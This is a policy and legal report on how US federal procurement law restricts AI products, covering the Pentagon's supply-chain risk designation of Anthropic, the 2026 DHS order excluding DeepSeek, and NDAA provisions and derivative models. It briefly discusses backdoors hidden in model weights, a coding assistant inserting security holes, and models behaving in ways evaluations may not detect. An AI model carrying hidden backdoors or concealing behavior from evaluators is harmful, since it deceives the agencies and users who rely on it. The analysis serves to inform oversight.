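Contractors build and run much of the government's technology, so an order that bound only federal employees would leave much of that technology uncovered. Since December 2023, an interim rule from DoD, GSA and NASA has applied FASCSA orders to contracts. The rule, *Federal Acquisition Regulation*, added clause 52.204-30 to the federal purchasing rulebook of the same name (the FAR). The clause bars contractors from supplying a banned product to the government or using one to perform the contract.

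A company that wants a contract first searches SAM.gov, the government's website for contractors, for orders that apply. If an order isn't posted there, the agency lists it in its request for offers. By submitting an offer, the company represents that it has made a "reasonable inquiry" and is not proposing anything banned. If it cannot avoid a banned product, it must disclose this, and the agency may seek a waiver.

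The winning contractor must check SAM.gov again at least every three months. If a new order might affect its supply chain, it must inquire again, and it must report any banned product within three business days of finding it. Within a further ten business days, it must explain what it has done to limit the damage and prevent a repeat. It must include the same terms in its subcontracts, even those for ordinary commercial products, but subcontractors do not have to make the quarterly check.

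A reasonable inquiry covers information the contractor already has and does not require an audit. This works tolerably well for branded software, because the invoice shows who made it, but badly for derivative models. If a vendor has fine-tuned DeepSeek's weights and renamed the result, the contractor's files may never mention DeepSeek. The contractor could then inquire in good faith and still deliver a product built on those weights.

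In 2025 the government began rewriting the FAR. The new *Part 40—Information Security and Supply Chain Security* (2025) brings together the security prohibitions that were spread across several parts of the regulation. Contracts under the new text use one combined clause, 52.240-91, instead of the separate ones. Older contracts keep their original clauses, so a contractor may have to follow both versions for some years.

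### The order against Acronis

The government issued the first public order under FASCSA in September 2025, against the Swiss cybersecurity firm Acronis AG, according to *Anthropic Challenges DoW’s Supply Chain Risk Designation*, by the US law firm Kilpatrick. FASCSA had been enacted nearly seven years earlier.

The Director of National Intelligence issued the order, so it applies to the intelligence agencies and their most sensitive systems. A contractor that manages backups for one of those agencies would have to search its records for Acronis products, ask its subcontractors to do the same, and report anything it found within three business days. A company that sells only to the Department of Agriculture could keep using Acronis. Many contractors sell to both kinds of agency, and some would probably find it easier to stop using the software entirely than to prove which copy serves which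 customer.

The order against Acronis, a Swiss company, already showed that FASCSA can reach suppliers from countries that the United States does not treat as adversaries. Outsiders can learn little from it about how much evidence the government needs. The issuing official must explain the grounds to the supplier, as far as secrecy allows, and notify Congress, but does not have to publish reasons. The public therefore cannot tell whether the case rested on Acronis's ownership, its software or something else.

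### Two powers that bypass the council

An agency head can act without waiting for the council under section 4713 of Title 41, which is also part of FASCSA. The agency's chief procurement and information officers first make a joint recommendation. The supplier then receives notice and has 30 days to respond (Inside Government Contracts, 2019). After that, the agency head must determine in writing that the action is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The agency can then refuse to contract with the supplier and stop its contractors from using the supplier on agency work.

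If the agency head finds that an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, the notice can come afterward, "as soon as practicable".

Section 3252 of Title 10, the part of federal law that governs the armed forces, gives the defense secretary a further power, which applies to defense purchases involving national security systems. The definition of risk is similar, but the danger must come from "an adversary". Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) pointed out this requirement when the Pentagon first threatened to use the power against an American company.

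| | FASCSA order | Section 4713 | Section 3252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One of three officials, after the council recommends it | The head of one agency | The defense secretary |
| Which purchases | Those of all agencies in that official's group | Those of that agency | Defense purchases for national security systems |
| Source of the danger | "Any person" | "Any person" | "An adversary" |
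| Court | D.C. Circuit only | D.C. Circuit only | A federal trial court, in Anthropic's case |

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Anthropic develops the Claude models and had supplied them to the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Its contracts ruled out using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until February 27 to accept the language. Anthropic refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

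On February 27 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth publicly directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. The formal determinations followed on March 3, one under section 3252 and one under section 4713. On March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

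Law firms disagreed about whether the second designation was a FASCSA order. Mayer Brown (2026) described it as one that reached contractors through clause 52.204-30, though only for the department's own procurements. Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* stated that the government had not issued a FASCSA exclusion order against Anthropic. Wiley's reading fits the clause better, because the FAR defines a FASCSA order as one that the three officials issue under the council's regulation, and the council played no part here. The difference had practical effects for contractors, who by July were receiving requests to certify that they did not use Anthropic's products. Mayer Brown advised them to read each request line by line before signing.

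The Pentagon's grounds concerned control over Claude's behavior. Anthropic trains Claude to follow principles the company wrote and to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons. According to the appeals court's opinion, these restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract barred using Claude in a military operation then under way overseas. The department concluded that it could not be sure the model would work when needed. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the supporting memorandum, also accused the company of bad motives.

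Anthropic mainly objected that its case did not resemble the danger Congress had in mind, because it had no ties to a foreign adversary, had stated its restrictions openly in a contract, and the department had known about them. It also argued that it could not control its models once the government deployed them in classified settings, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). If so, an agency running Claude on a classified network was in much the same position as one running downloaded weights.

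The company also argued that Hegseth was punishing it for its views on AI safety, in breach of the First Amendment, and that he had skipped the notice the law required. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that the company's lawyer told the appeals court the department could simply stop buying Claude, which would be less intrusive than a damaging public label. That would solve the problem of the department's own purchases, but it would not by itself remove Claude from products that other contractors had built on it, which was part of the department's stated concern.

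### Two courts, two answers

Because the Pentagon had used two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On March 9, it challenged the section 3252 designation in a federal trial court in California and the section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation on March 26, along with the directives from Trump and Hegseth. On August 27, after the government had submitted the record behind its actions, she ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its claims. She called that record "slim" and found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation resting on an "empty invocation of national security" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

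The D.C. Circuit took a different view and on April 8 refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case went on. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But it agreed to hear the case quickly.

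On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one against Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

The majority first decided that the definition of supply-chain risk does not require hostile intent. It read "manipulate" to mean skillfully arrange, operate or control something, and "deny" to mean decline to grant or allow it. In the majority's view, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks fits the definition whatever its reasons, because it controls how the model works and declines to allow some uses. The majority described the test as "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in the case.

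With that settled, the majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion. Anthropic admitted that it built restrictions into Claude, and the record contained examples of refusals. Judges also give the executive branch extra deference on national security.

The majority rejected the constitutional claims too. It held that the department had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had then given the company a fair chance to contest them. On free speech, it found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Judge Lin had found retaliation in the parallel designation, which the same secretary made on the same day in the same dispute. The two courts applied different statutes, but their First Amendment conclusions are hard to reconcile.

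Judge Karen Henderson's dissent focused on the definition of a supply-chain risk. She concluded from the statute's wording and legislative history that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". At the hearing in May, she had told the lawyers that she saw no evidence of maliciousness. She also warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a supply-chain risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the department thinks unreasonable.

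The wording partly supports each side. The majority can argue that Congress required malice for one verb and could have repeated the requirement. But a general phrase at the end of a list usually takes its meaning from the items before it, and "otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage, malicious functions and the extraction of data. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own account of the threats suggested a different reading. The law's origin in the Kaspersky affair supports Frazier and Henderson. Even on Henderson's reading, an official could act against an honest company if someone else might tamper with its product.

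The majority's reading could also make it easier to exclude foreign open-weight models. If "manipulate" means only "control", a government lawyer could argue that the political slant trained into DeepSeek's weights is itself a supply-chain risk, without finding a hidden backdoor or proving that anyone meant harm. The same argument would apply to the safety refusals that American developers build into their models, including those that agencies can download. The official would still have to show that the action was necessary for national security and that no milder measure would be enough. After this ruling, those conditions are the main limits on the power.

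Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, if possible before all its judges. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Judge Lin's decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of November 20, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case, and the section 4713 exclusion remained in force for Pentagon contracts.

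## What does the 2026 DeepSeek order cover?

Homeland Security used the longer FASCSA process against DeepSeek. The FASC recommended an order, and Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued it as Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01, with a release date of July 24, 2026. The department published it in the Federal Register on October 20 as document 2026-21447.

Mullin barred civilian agencies from buying from DeepSeek and told them to remove its products. He also told them to remove other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", a phrase he did not define. Nearly all his stated reasons concern data reaching China through DeepSeek's own service. He wrote one sentence about the model weights, and the research he cited for it examined an iPhone app.

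### Companies, systems and duties

The order applies to Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co., Ltd and its affiliates. *DeepSeek Order* (2026), an editorial from the AI-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that the names "Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Basic Technology Research Co., Ltd." and "DeepSeek AG" also appear in the published file. The word "affiliates" probably covers High-Flyer regardless of who owns DeepSeek, so the order avoids the ownership problem in the Senate's bill.

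DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer in the order (Johnson, 2026, *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*). National security officials are also worried about Moonshot AI and Alibaba, but the order does not stop agencies from downloading Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro or Alibaba's Qwen models.

The order covers the information systems of civilian executive agencies, except their national security systems and those that hold sensitive compartmented information. It also excludes the ordinary office computers of the Pentagon and the House of Representatives, so the 2025 restrictions still matter in both places. Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek, as Yonhap noted. Under the Federal Acquisition Security Council's rules, an order covers a company's own systems only to the extent that it applies to the company as a federal contractor or subcontractor.

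Bot Mutiny, quoting the order, describes two duties for agencies. They must exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from procurement "effective immediately", including from lists of approved products, lists of service providers' equipment and online marketplaces. They must also remove DeepSeek's products from their systems immediately or seek an exception. In Bot Mutiny's summary, the phrase about third-party products applies only to the removal duty. In theory, an agency could therefore buy a vendor's derivative and have to remove it the same day. No sensible contracting officer would do this, so the two duties probably cover the same products in practice.

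It is hard for an agency to act "immediately" on software it may not know it has. The 2017 directive against Kaspersky gave agencies time to search, and Kaspersky's programs were easier to find because they carried the company's name, which a derivative of DeepSeek's model may not.

### Exceptions, and a deadline that passed before publication

An agency that wanted to keep a DeepSeek product had to ask in writing within 60 days after the order was issued. It had to give a "compelling justification", such as the effect on a mission-critical function or on the national interest, and describe any other measures that would reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that helps civilian agencies defend their networks, approves or refuses each request in writing. An agency running the weights on an isolated server could have cited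 the isolation as a measure that reduced the risk, but it would still have had to show why it needed this model rather than another.

Counted from July 24, the 60 days ran out on September 22, four weeks before the order appeared in the Federal Register. (Johnson dated Mullin's letter June 26, which would put the deadline earlier still, but EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) reported that the cover gives July 24. Johnson also wrote that agencies must apply "60 days in advance", which doesn't match the text that Bot Mutiny quotes.)

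Agencies presumably received the order in July, but their vendors may well not have learned of it until October. By then, it was too late for a vendor with a DeepSeek derivative in its product to prompt its customers to apply by the deadline. An agency that discovers such a product in December has also missed the deadline. CISA might accept a late request, but the quoted text includes no guarantee that it will.

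The first FASCSA order, against Acronis, was also published late. It took effect on July 11, 2025, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence posted it on SAM.gov 69 days later, on September 18, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). The gap for DeepSeek was 88 days. An agency may have good reason to search its systems quietly before the supplier's customers find out. But the public rules make contractors responsible for keeping banned products out, and they can't do that for an order they haven't seen.

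Until they finish removing DeepSeek, agencies "are encouraged", but not required, to monitor traffic in and out of their networks, add logging and controls against data theft, and flag unusual activity. These steps would help find an employee using DeepSeek's app, or an AI agent sending files to an unfamiliar address, but they would reveal little about a model that runs on an isolated machine and only returns text.

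### The stated risks

Mullin wrote that DeepSeek's models present "multiple threat vectors". Most of the ones he listed depend on sending something to DeepSeek.

| Risk stated in the order | DeepSeek's hosted service | Weights on an isolated agency server |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's servers are in China | Applies | Does not apply |
| Chinese law gives the state wide access to companies' infrastructure | Applies | Does not apply to the agency's data |
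| Creating an account gives DeepSeek personal information and may let it track users | Applies | Does not apply, since there is no account |
| Prompts may carry sensitive data to China, where it could yield intelligence | Applies | Does not apply |
| The iPhone app has critical vulnerabilities | Applies to the app | Does not apply |
| The models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" | Applies | Applies |

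The evidence for the hosted service's risks is solid and includes DeepSeek's own privacy policy, which the order cites. Some of these risks are not unique to DeepSeek. Johnson observed that American services also collect personal data and take in prompts, so DeepSeek differs in which government can demand the data.

The point about Chinese law could also support a concern about weights. Officials with access to DeepSeek's infrastructure could in principle tamper with a model before the company publishes it, and every copy would then contain the changes. But in the passages that Bot Mutiny quotes, Mullin draws a conclusion only about data.

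The remaining sentence concerns malware and "other security vulnerabilities". Malware usually means malicious code, which here would be in the model files, while the second phrase is broad enough to include a backdoor in the weights. As evidence, the order cites a NowSecure study that found "multiple critical vulnerabilities" in DeepSeek's iPhone app. The Stochastic Parrot found no other research behind the sentence. The model runs on DeepSeek's servers, so the researchers could not have learned anything about its weights by taking apart the app. NowSecure had suggested running the weights as an alternative to the app.

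NIST had published two evaluations based on direct tests of DeepSeek's models. These were better sources, but according to The Stochastic Parrot, the footnotes cite neither. The footnotes do cite the House select committee's report, but its only conclusion that applies to the weights is about censorship, not malware.

The published summary may omit some of the government's evidence. Mullin acted after reviewing the council's recommendation and "affiliated evidence", which the department has not released and some of which could concern the weights. The government would also benefit from the September decision against Anthropic, which Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* described as resting on a broad reading of FASCSA.

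Even so, the order is most open to legal challenge where it covers the model's weights. Foreign ownership alone cannot support an order, but Mullin gave ample other grounds for covering the hosted service. For a copy on an isolated server, the only public reasons are the developer's nationality and one sentence with an irrelevant citation. A court might well still uphold the whole order without requiring separate evidence for each way of using the model.

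The order also does not rely on the accusation that DeepSeek improperly trained its models on answers from American ones, which American officials have pressed hard. On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory about DeepSeek and five other Chinese AI companies. The agencies wrote that since at least late 2024 these companies had extracted "billions of tokens" (a token is a word or piece of a word) from leading American models through millions of requests, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They called this malicious distillation. The order was issued six weeks before the advisory, which is probably why it doesn't cite it. The advisory would have added little on security anyway, because it supports a complaint that DeepSeek took something of value from American companies, and learning from American models' answers does not make a model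 more dangerous to run.

### "Developed using DeepSeek implementations"

The order never mentions model weights, according to The Stochastic Parrot, so whether it covers them depends on its more general wording. DeepSeek's published weights are almost certainly a DeepSeek product, because the company makes, names and releases them. A removal order can apply to a product that nobody paid for. An agency with V4 on its own server should assume it has to remove the model.

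Whether the DeepSeek order covers derivatives depends on its phrase about third parties. The Acronis order gives no guidance, because it covered only articles "provided by Acronis" (quoted in Mondaq's *Off the Supply Chain*), so contractors had to look for only one corporate group's goods. Contractors therefore have no established legal reading of "implementations" to rely on. Lawyers found even the Acronis order unclear in places, and the National Law Review warned that contractors were "left to speculate" about what counts as prohibited "use" under the contract clause.

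Software engineers normally use "implementation" to mean a working version of something, in this case a working copy of the model. On a narrow reading, the order covers a third party's product only if it contains or calls such a copy. But "developed using", read literally, covers anything a company built with DeepSeek's help, even if no trace of the model remains. Five cases show how much the order's scope depends on which reading applies.

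The order very probably covers **a copy hosted by an American cloud company**. Amazon's DeepSeek service on Bedrock is a third party's service built on a DeepSeek model, and the weights inside it are DeepSeek's product. Mullin's concerns are mainly about data, and none of those apply here because the prompts go to Amazon. But an agency that moved from DeepSeek's app to Bedrock in 2025 to protect its data would still have to stop using the model.

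**A fine-tuned version of DeepSeek sold by an American firm** is the clearest example of a third-party product developed using DeepSeek, and the order covers it on either reading. The council's regulation in the eCFR defines a source as a supplier "at any tier", so DeepSeek can count as a supplier even when its weights arrive inside someone else's product. The same reasoning applies to compressed and merged versions. But the order sets no minimum for how much of DeepSeek's model must remain, so it is unclear whether a merge with a small DeepSeek component is covered.

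**A Llama or Qwen model trained on DeepSeek's outputs.** DeepSeek released several of these models itself, and those are its own products. If an American firm made the model, it contains no DeepSeek weights and sends DeepSeek nothing. But the firm used a running DeepSeek model to develop it, so the literal reading covers it and the narrow one doesn't. The case for coverage is weaker still if the firm trained on a public dataset that includes some answers from DeepSeek's model, since the firm may never have run that model or dealt with DeepSeek.

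**A product that calls DeepSeek for one feature.** Suppose a help-desk program uses DeepSeek only to translate text, which it sends to DeepSeek's servers. The order covers the program on both readings, and Mullin's reasons fit well because agency text goes to China. The order requires the agency to remove whole products and services, so it can't just tell staff to avoid the translation feature. The vendor could supply a version that uses another model. On the literal reading, the order could still cover that version because the product once used DeepSeek, but it would be odd to punish a vendor for fixing the problem.

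**Software written with DeepSeek's help.** A programmer who asked DeepSeek to draft part of a payroll system has literally developed it using DeepSeek. If the order covers such software, agencies would have to remove an unknown amount of ordinary software without records to identify it. A coding assistant with a backdoor could insert a security hole, but the remedy is to review the code, as with any programmer's work. Homeland Security probably didn't intend the order to reach this far.

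| Case | Contains DeepSeek's weights | Sends data to DeepSeek | Covered by the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American cloud company's copy | Yes | No | Very probably |
| American firm's fine-tune | Yes, altered | No | Very probably |
| Another firm's Llama or Qwen model trained on DeepSeek's outputs | No | No | Unclear |
| Product that calls DeepSeek for one feature | No | Yes | Yes |
| Software written with DeepSeek's help | No | No | Probably not, though the words allow it |

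The order is most workable if read to cover products that contain DeepSeek's weights, altered or not, and products that send prompts to a DeepSeek model. This reading gives "developed using" some effect without requiring agencies to investigate how each programmer worked. But Homeland Security chose broader wording, and a cautious contracting officer may enforce it as written.

### What contractors can do

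A contractor first needs to know whether the order applies to any of its civilian agency work. It should ask its contracting officer in addition to making its quarterly check of SAM.gov. The National Law Review reported that the General Services Administration had already sent notices that the Acronis order applied.

If the order applies, the required inquiry into the contractor's own records may turn up nothing about derivatives. A contractor that wants a real answer could put a few questions to each supplier of AI software in writing:

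- Which model does the product run, and which model did that one start from?
- Did anyone train it on DeepSeek's outputs?
- Does any feature send data to DeepSeek, directly or through another company?
- Will the supplier give notice before it changes the model?

The first and third questions should settle most cases. If a supplier answers yes only to the second, the contractor can describe the facts to the contracting officer and ask for a written view before delivery. An officer who doesn't know the answer may refuse the product, but asking is still safer than choosing the convenient reading and having to defend it later.

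Contractors also have to watch how their own staff use DeepSeek. An engineer who pastes agency code into its chatbot would probably breach the contract clause, even if the finished software could stay on the agency's systems. Mullin mentioned vendors' prompts as a way sensitive data could reach China.

### The response

Beijing objected on the day the notice appeared, according to SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026). Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposed "overstretching the concept of national security and politicizing technology and trade issues" and would protect its companies' rights. The headline of Chan (2026), *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban*, attributes the remark about overstretching to DeepSeek, but Bot Mutiny attributes it to the ministry and found no statement from the company.

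Neither Bot Mutiny nor Johnson reported a court challenge. If Homeland Security notified DeepSeek in July, the 60-day period for challenging the order ended before the public knew about it.

Congress has since turned to the problem of finding the models. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, had already identified third-party products as the hard part of enforcement. In a joint report released on November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. The report groups some of its recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running". The chairmen compared the models to the cheap Huawei equipment that small American carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012, and which later cost billions of dollars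 to remove. They also reported that Chinese models can differ in behavior and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect, which is a more direct reason to worry about downloaded weights than anything Mullin cited in July.

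## Which laws and contract clauses bar AI by country or company of origin?

Mullin had to give reasons beyond DeepSeek's nationality, because FASCSA does not allow orders based on foreign ownership alone. Congress can name a company or a country in a new statute without first giving the company a chance to respond. It named DeepSeek in the annual defense authorization act in December 2025. An agency can also write a rule about origin into its contracts, as the General Services Administration (GSA) tried to do in 2026.

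Only DeepSeek and companies tied to its backer, High-Flyer, face an outright statutory ban on their models. Most provisions about Chinese AI in general either let officials impose a ban or are still proposals.

### Section 1532 and the Defense Department

In section 1532 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Congress gave the defense secretary 30 days, until January 2026, to require the removal of "covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems and devices. The term covers any AI, or successor AI, that DeepSeek developed. It also covers AI from High-Flyer and from any entity that High-Flyer owns, funds, supports or holds at least a 20% stake in. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

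Section 1532 avoids two weaknesses of the Senate's DeepSeek bill, which covers an "application or service" from High-Flyer or an entity it owns. Section 1532 names DeepSeek, so the ban doesn't depend on who owns the company. Its phrase "any artificial intelligence" is also broad enough to include weights on an isolated server. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, likewise reads the section as covering all of DeepSeek's models.

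For other developers, Congress asked for much less. The secretary had to "consider" issuing guidance against AI from a "covered artificial intelligence company" where the secretary determines that it poses a risk to national security. A company that produces or provides AI models or applications falls into this group if it meets any one of these conditions:

- It is on the Consolidated Screening List, which the Commerce Department compiles from several government lists of parties under sanctions or export restrictions, or on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies (the "1260H list", after the section of the 2021 defense act that created it).
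- It is domiciled in a "covered nation", meaning China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.
- The secretary finds that it is subject to "unmitigated" ownership, control or influence by one of those countries. The test comes from the program that decides which companies may handle classified work, and "unmitigated" means that the company has no safeguards the government accepts.

Section 1532 lets the secretary decide whether to prohibit AI systems from covered nations. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the section as prohibiting them, so a contractor relying on that summary might remove a Chinese model that the law still allows.

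Congress applied the DeepSeek ban directly to contractors, who may not use the company's AI "with respect to the performance of a contract" with the department. An engineer who uses DeepSeek to draft a report for the Pentagon breaks this rule even if no DeepSeek software reaches a Pentagon computer. The same engineer may use the model on work for a commercial client. If the secretary issues guidance against another company's AI, the contractor ban automatically covers that AI too.

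The secretary can waive any of these prohibitions case by case for scientific research, for testing and other analysis needed for national security, for counterterrorism, counterintelligence and similar operations, or for mission-critical functions. The secretary must then take whatever steps seem necessary to reduce the risk. Those steps could include isolating the system from the internet, but isolation is not a ground for a waiver. An office that wants to use DeepSeek's weights for routine paperwork therefore has no obvious ground for a waiver, however well it secures the server.

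There is little public evidence that the Pentagon has carried out section 1532. The Pentagon's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), issued in July, contains its current contracting rules on supply-chain security. (A class deviation is an agency's replacement for part of the purchasing regulations, which it can use before a formal rulemaking.) It lists six statutory provisions on Chinese companies that the rules implement, and section 1532 is not among them. If the secretary ordered DeepSeek's removal or decided against wider guidance, he seems to have done so in documents that are not public.

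Congress wrote the contractor ban to take effect without such a document. But contractors lack the details that the FASCSA clause supplies, such as how thoroughly to search, how soon to report a discovery, and what to put in a subcontract. A company that finds DeepSeek in a supplier's product halfway through a Pentagon contract knows that it must stop using DeepSeek on that contract, but has little guidance on what else to do.

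### Five models under section 1532

The ban clearly covers **DeepSeek's own models**, whether they are used through the company's app, Amazon's copy or the downloaded weights. It should also cover DeepSeek's distilled versions of Llama and Qwen, because DeepSeek developed them.

**Alibaba's Qwen** meets the definition of a covered company's AI, but that alone does not ban it. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, according to *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (Baptista and Chen, 2026). Alibaba denies any military ties and sued to get off the list. On October 26 a federal judge granted Alibaba a preliminary injunction against a related lobbying rule. The injunction bars the Pentagon from refusing a company a contract because it shares a lobbyist with Alibaba, but it did not remove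 Alibaba from the list.

If Alibaba wins its case, the secretary could probably still treat it as a company domiciled in China. Alibaba could respond that its parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands and that section 1532 does not define "domiciled". Until the secretary issues guidance, however, section 1532 does not stop a Pentagon office from running Qwen on its own server.

The list of military companies restricts contracting. Since June 30, 2026, Pentagon contracting officers may not award, renew or extend a contract with a listed company operating in the United States, or with a company under its control. Contracts signed before that date can continue. From 2027, the restrictions will also cover buying a listed company's products or services through someone else, as Baptista and Chen reported. An office that downloads Qwen for free has not bought anything from Alibaba, so neither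 restriction clearly applies to it.

A vendor that sells the Pentagon a product containing Qwen faces more risk. The July rules exempt "components" from the ban on contracting with listed companies. If the Pentagon makes the same exception for indirect purchases, the vendor could argue that Qwen is only a component. Some of the listed companies expect a much harsher result. A person familiar with their concerns told Baptista and Chen that the 2027 rule would completely remove Chinese products from defense contractors' supply chains.

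**Moonshot's Kimi** is covered by section 1532 whether or not Moonshot is on any list, because the company is domiciled in China. As with Qwen, the secretary may restrict it. Until then, the Pentagon can use Kimi, the strongest open-weight model available, without breaching section 1532.

**Mistral**, a French developer, is outside the definition because France is not a covered nation and being foreign is not enough by itself. Mistral would be included only if the secretary found that one of the four covered nations had unmitigated ownership, control or influence over it, or if the government put it on one of the lists.

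**An American firm's fine-tune of Qwen** is the hardest of the five cases. The American firm is not a covered company, and the secretary's power applies only to AI "developed by" a covered company. Alibaba developed most of the weights, but the American firm developed the version on sale. Congress did not mention derivatives, and "successor" more naturally means the same developer's next model than another company's adaptation.

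The question is more urgent for an American fine-tune of DeepSeek because the DeepSeek ban is already in force. DeepSeek mostly trained the weights in that product, so a contractor running it should assume that the ban applies. A model that someone else trained only on DeepSeek's outputs contains none of those weights and is probably outside section 1532. Homeland Security's order for civilian agencies may still cover such a model because it uses the phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations".

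### Section 6604 and the intelligence agencies

The same act contains a narrower rule for the intelligence agencies. It gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write standards requiring the removal of any "covered application" from national security systems run by these agencies or by contractors on their behalf. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* defines this only as "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service". The standards must include exceptions for national security and research, with instructions for reducing the risk in each case.

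In section 6604, Congress followed the pattern of its TikTok ban, so the section may not cover a copy of DeepSeek's model weights on a classified server. Kraus describes it as a ban on DeepSeek's "namesake application" and contrasts it with the broader section 1532.

Both sections cover the intelligence agencies inside the Defense Department. One of these, the National Security Agency, must follow section 1532 and remove DeepSeek's weights as well as the app. The CIA is outside the department and might have to remove only the app under section 6604. This difference has no obvious security reason and seems to have arisen because differently worded proposals ended up in the same 1,259-page act.

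### A government-wide list

The U.S. House of Representatives' *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) would replace bans on named companies with a list that officials keep up to date. Representative John Moolenaar, chairman of the House select committee that reported on DeepSeek, introduced the House version in June 2025. The bill would give the Federal Acquisition Security Council (FASC) 60 days to list any AI "produced or developed by a foreign adversary". The Office of Management and Budget would publish the list within 180 days, and the council would update it at least every 180 days.

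The bill's foreign adversaries are the same four countries as in section 1532. It covers companies based or organized there, companies in which owners from those countries together hold at least 20%, and anyone under their direction or control. An American start-up that sold a fifth of its shares to Chinese investors would be a "foreign adversary entity", even if Americans wrote all its code in the United States.

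The bill is less strict than its title suggests. Agency heads would have to "review and consider" listed AI for exclusion and removal, using at least their existing powers under section 4713, which the Pentagon used against Anthropic. After notifying the budget office and Congress in writing, they could approve exceptions for research, testing, counterterrorism or counterintelligence, or to protect mission-critical functions. An agency that considered removing a listed model but kept it would arguably have complied even without an exception.

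A developer could get off the list only by certifying that an adversary did not produce or develop its AI, and persuading the council with evidence. Proof that the model is safe would not help, so a Chinese laboratory would stay on the list even if it published its training data and passed every security test.

The bill also has two drafting problems. It defines "foreign adversary" as a country and uses a separate term, "foreign adversary entity", for companies. Read literally, the bill would therefore limit its list of AI developed by a "foreign adversary" to models made by governments, which is surely not what the sponsors meant. Agencies would also have to finish their reviews within 90 days of enactment, three months before the list is due to be published.

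Sections 1532 and 6604, which Congress passed six months later, contain no such list. Section 1532 has exceptions similar to the bill's. It also uses the same 20% threshold, but only for High-Flyer's stakes.

Neither the bill nor section 1532 deals with derivatives. The defense bill that Zhou described as before the Senate in 2026 would restrict models "substantially derived" from listed Chinese ones. In principle, that would settle the case of the Qwen fine-tune, but the restriction also covers distillation, which leaves less evidence for a contracting officer to find than any other form of derivation.

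### GSA's contract clause

GSA instead tried at first to require American AI. Many agencies buy through its contracts, so its standard terms affect them too. In March 2026 it published draft clause 552.239-7001 for contracts involving AI. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defined "American AI Systems" as those "developed and produced in the United States". The draft also prohibited contractors from using foreign AI systems, including components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-US entities", according to a legal notice on JD Supra.

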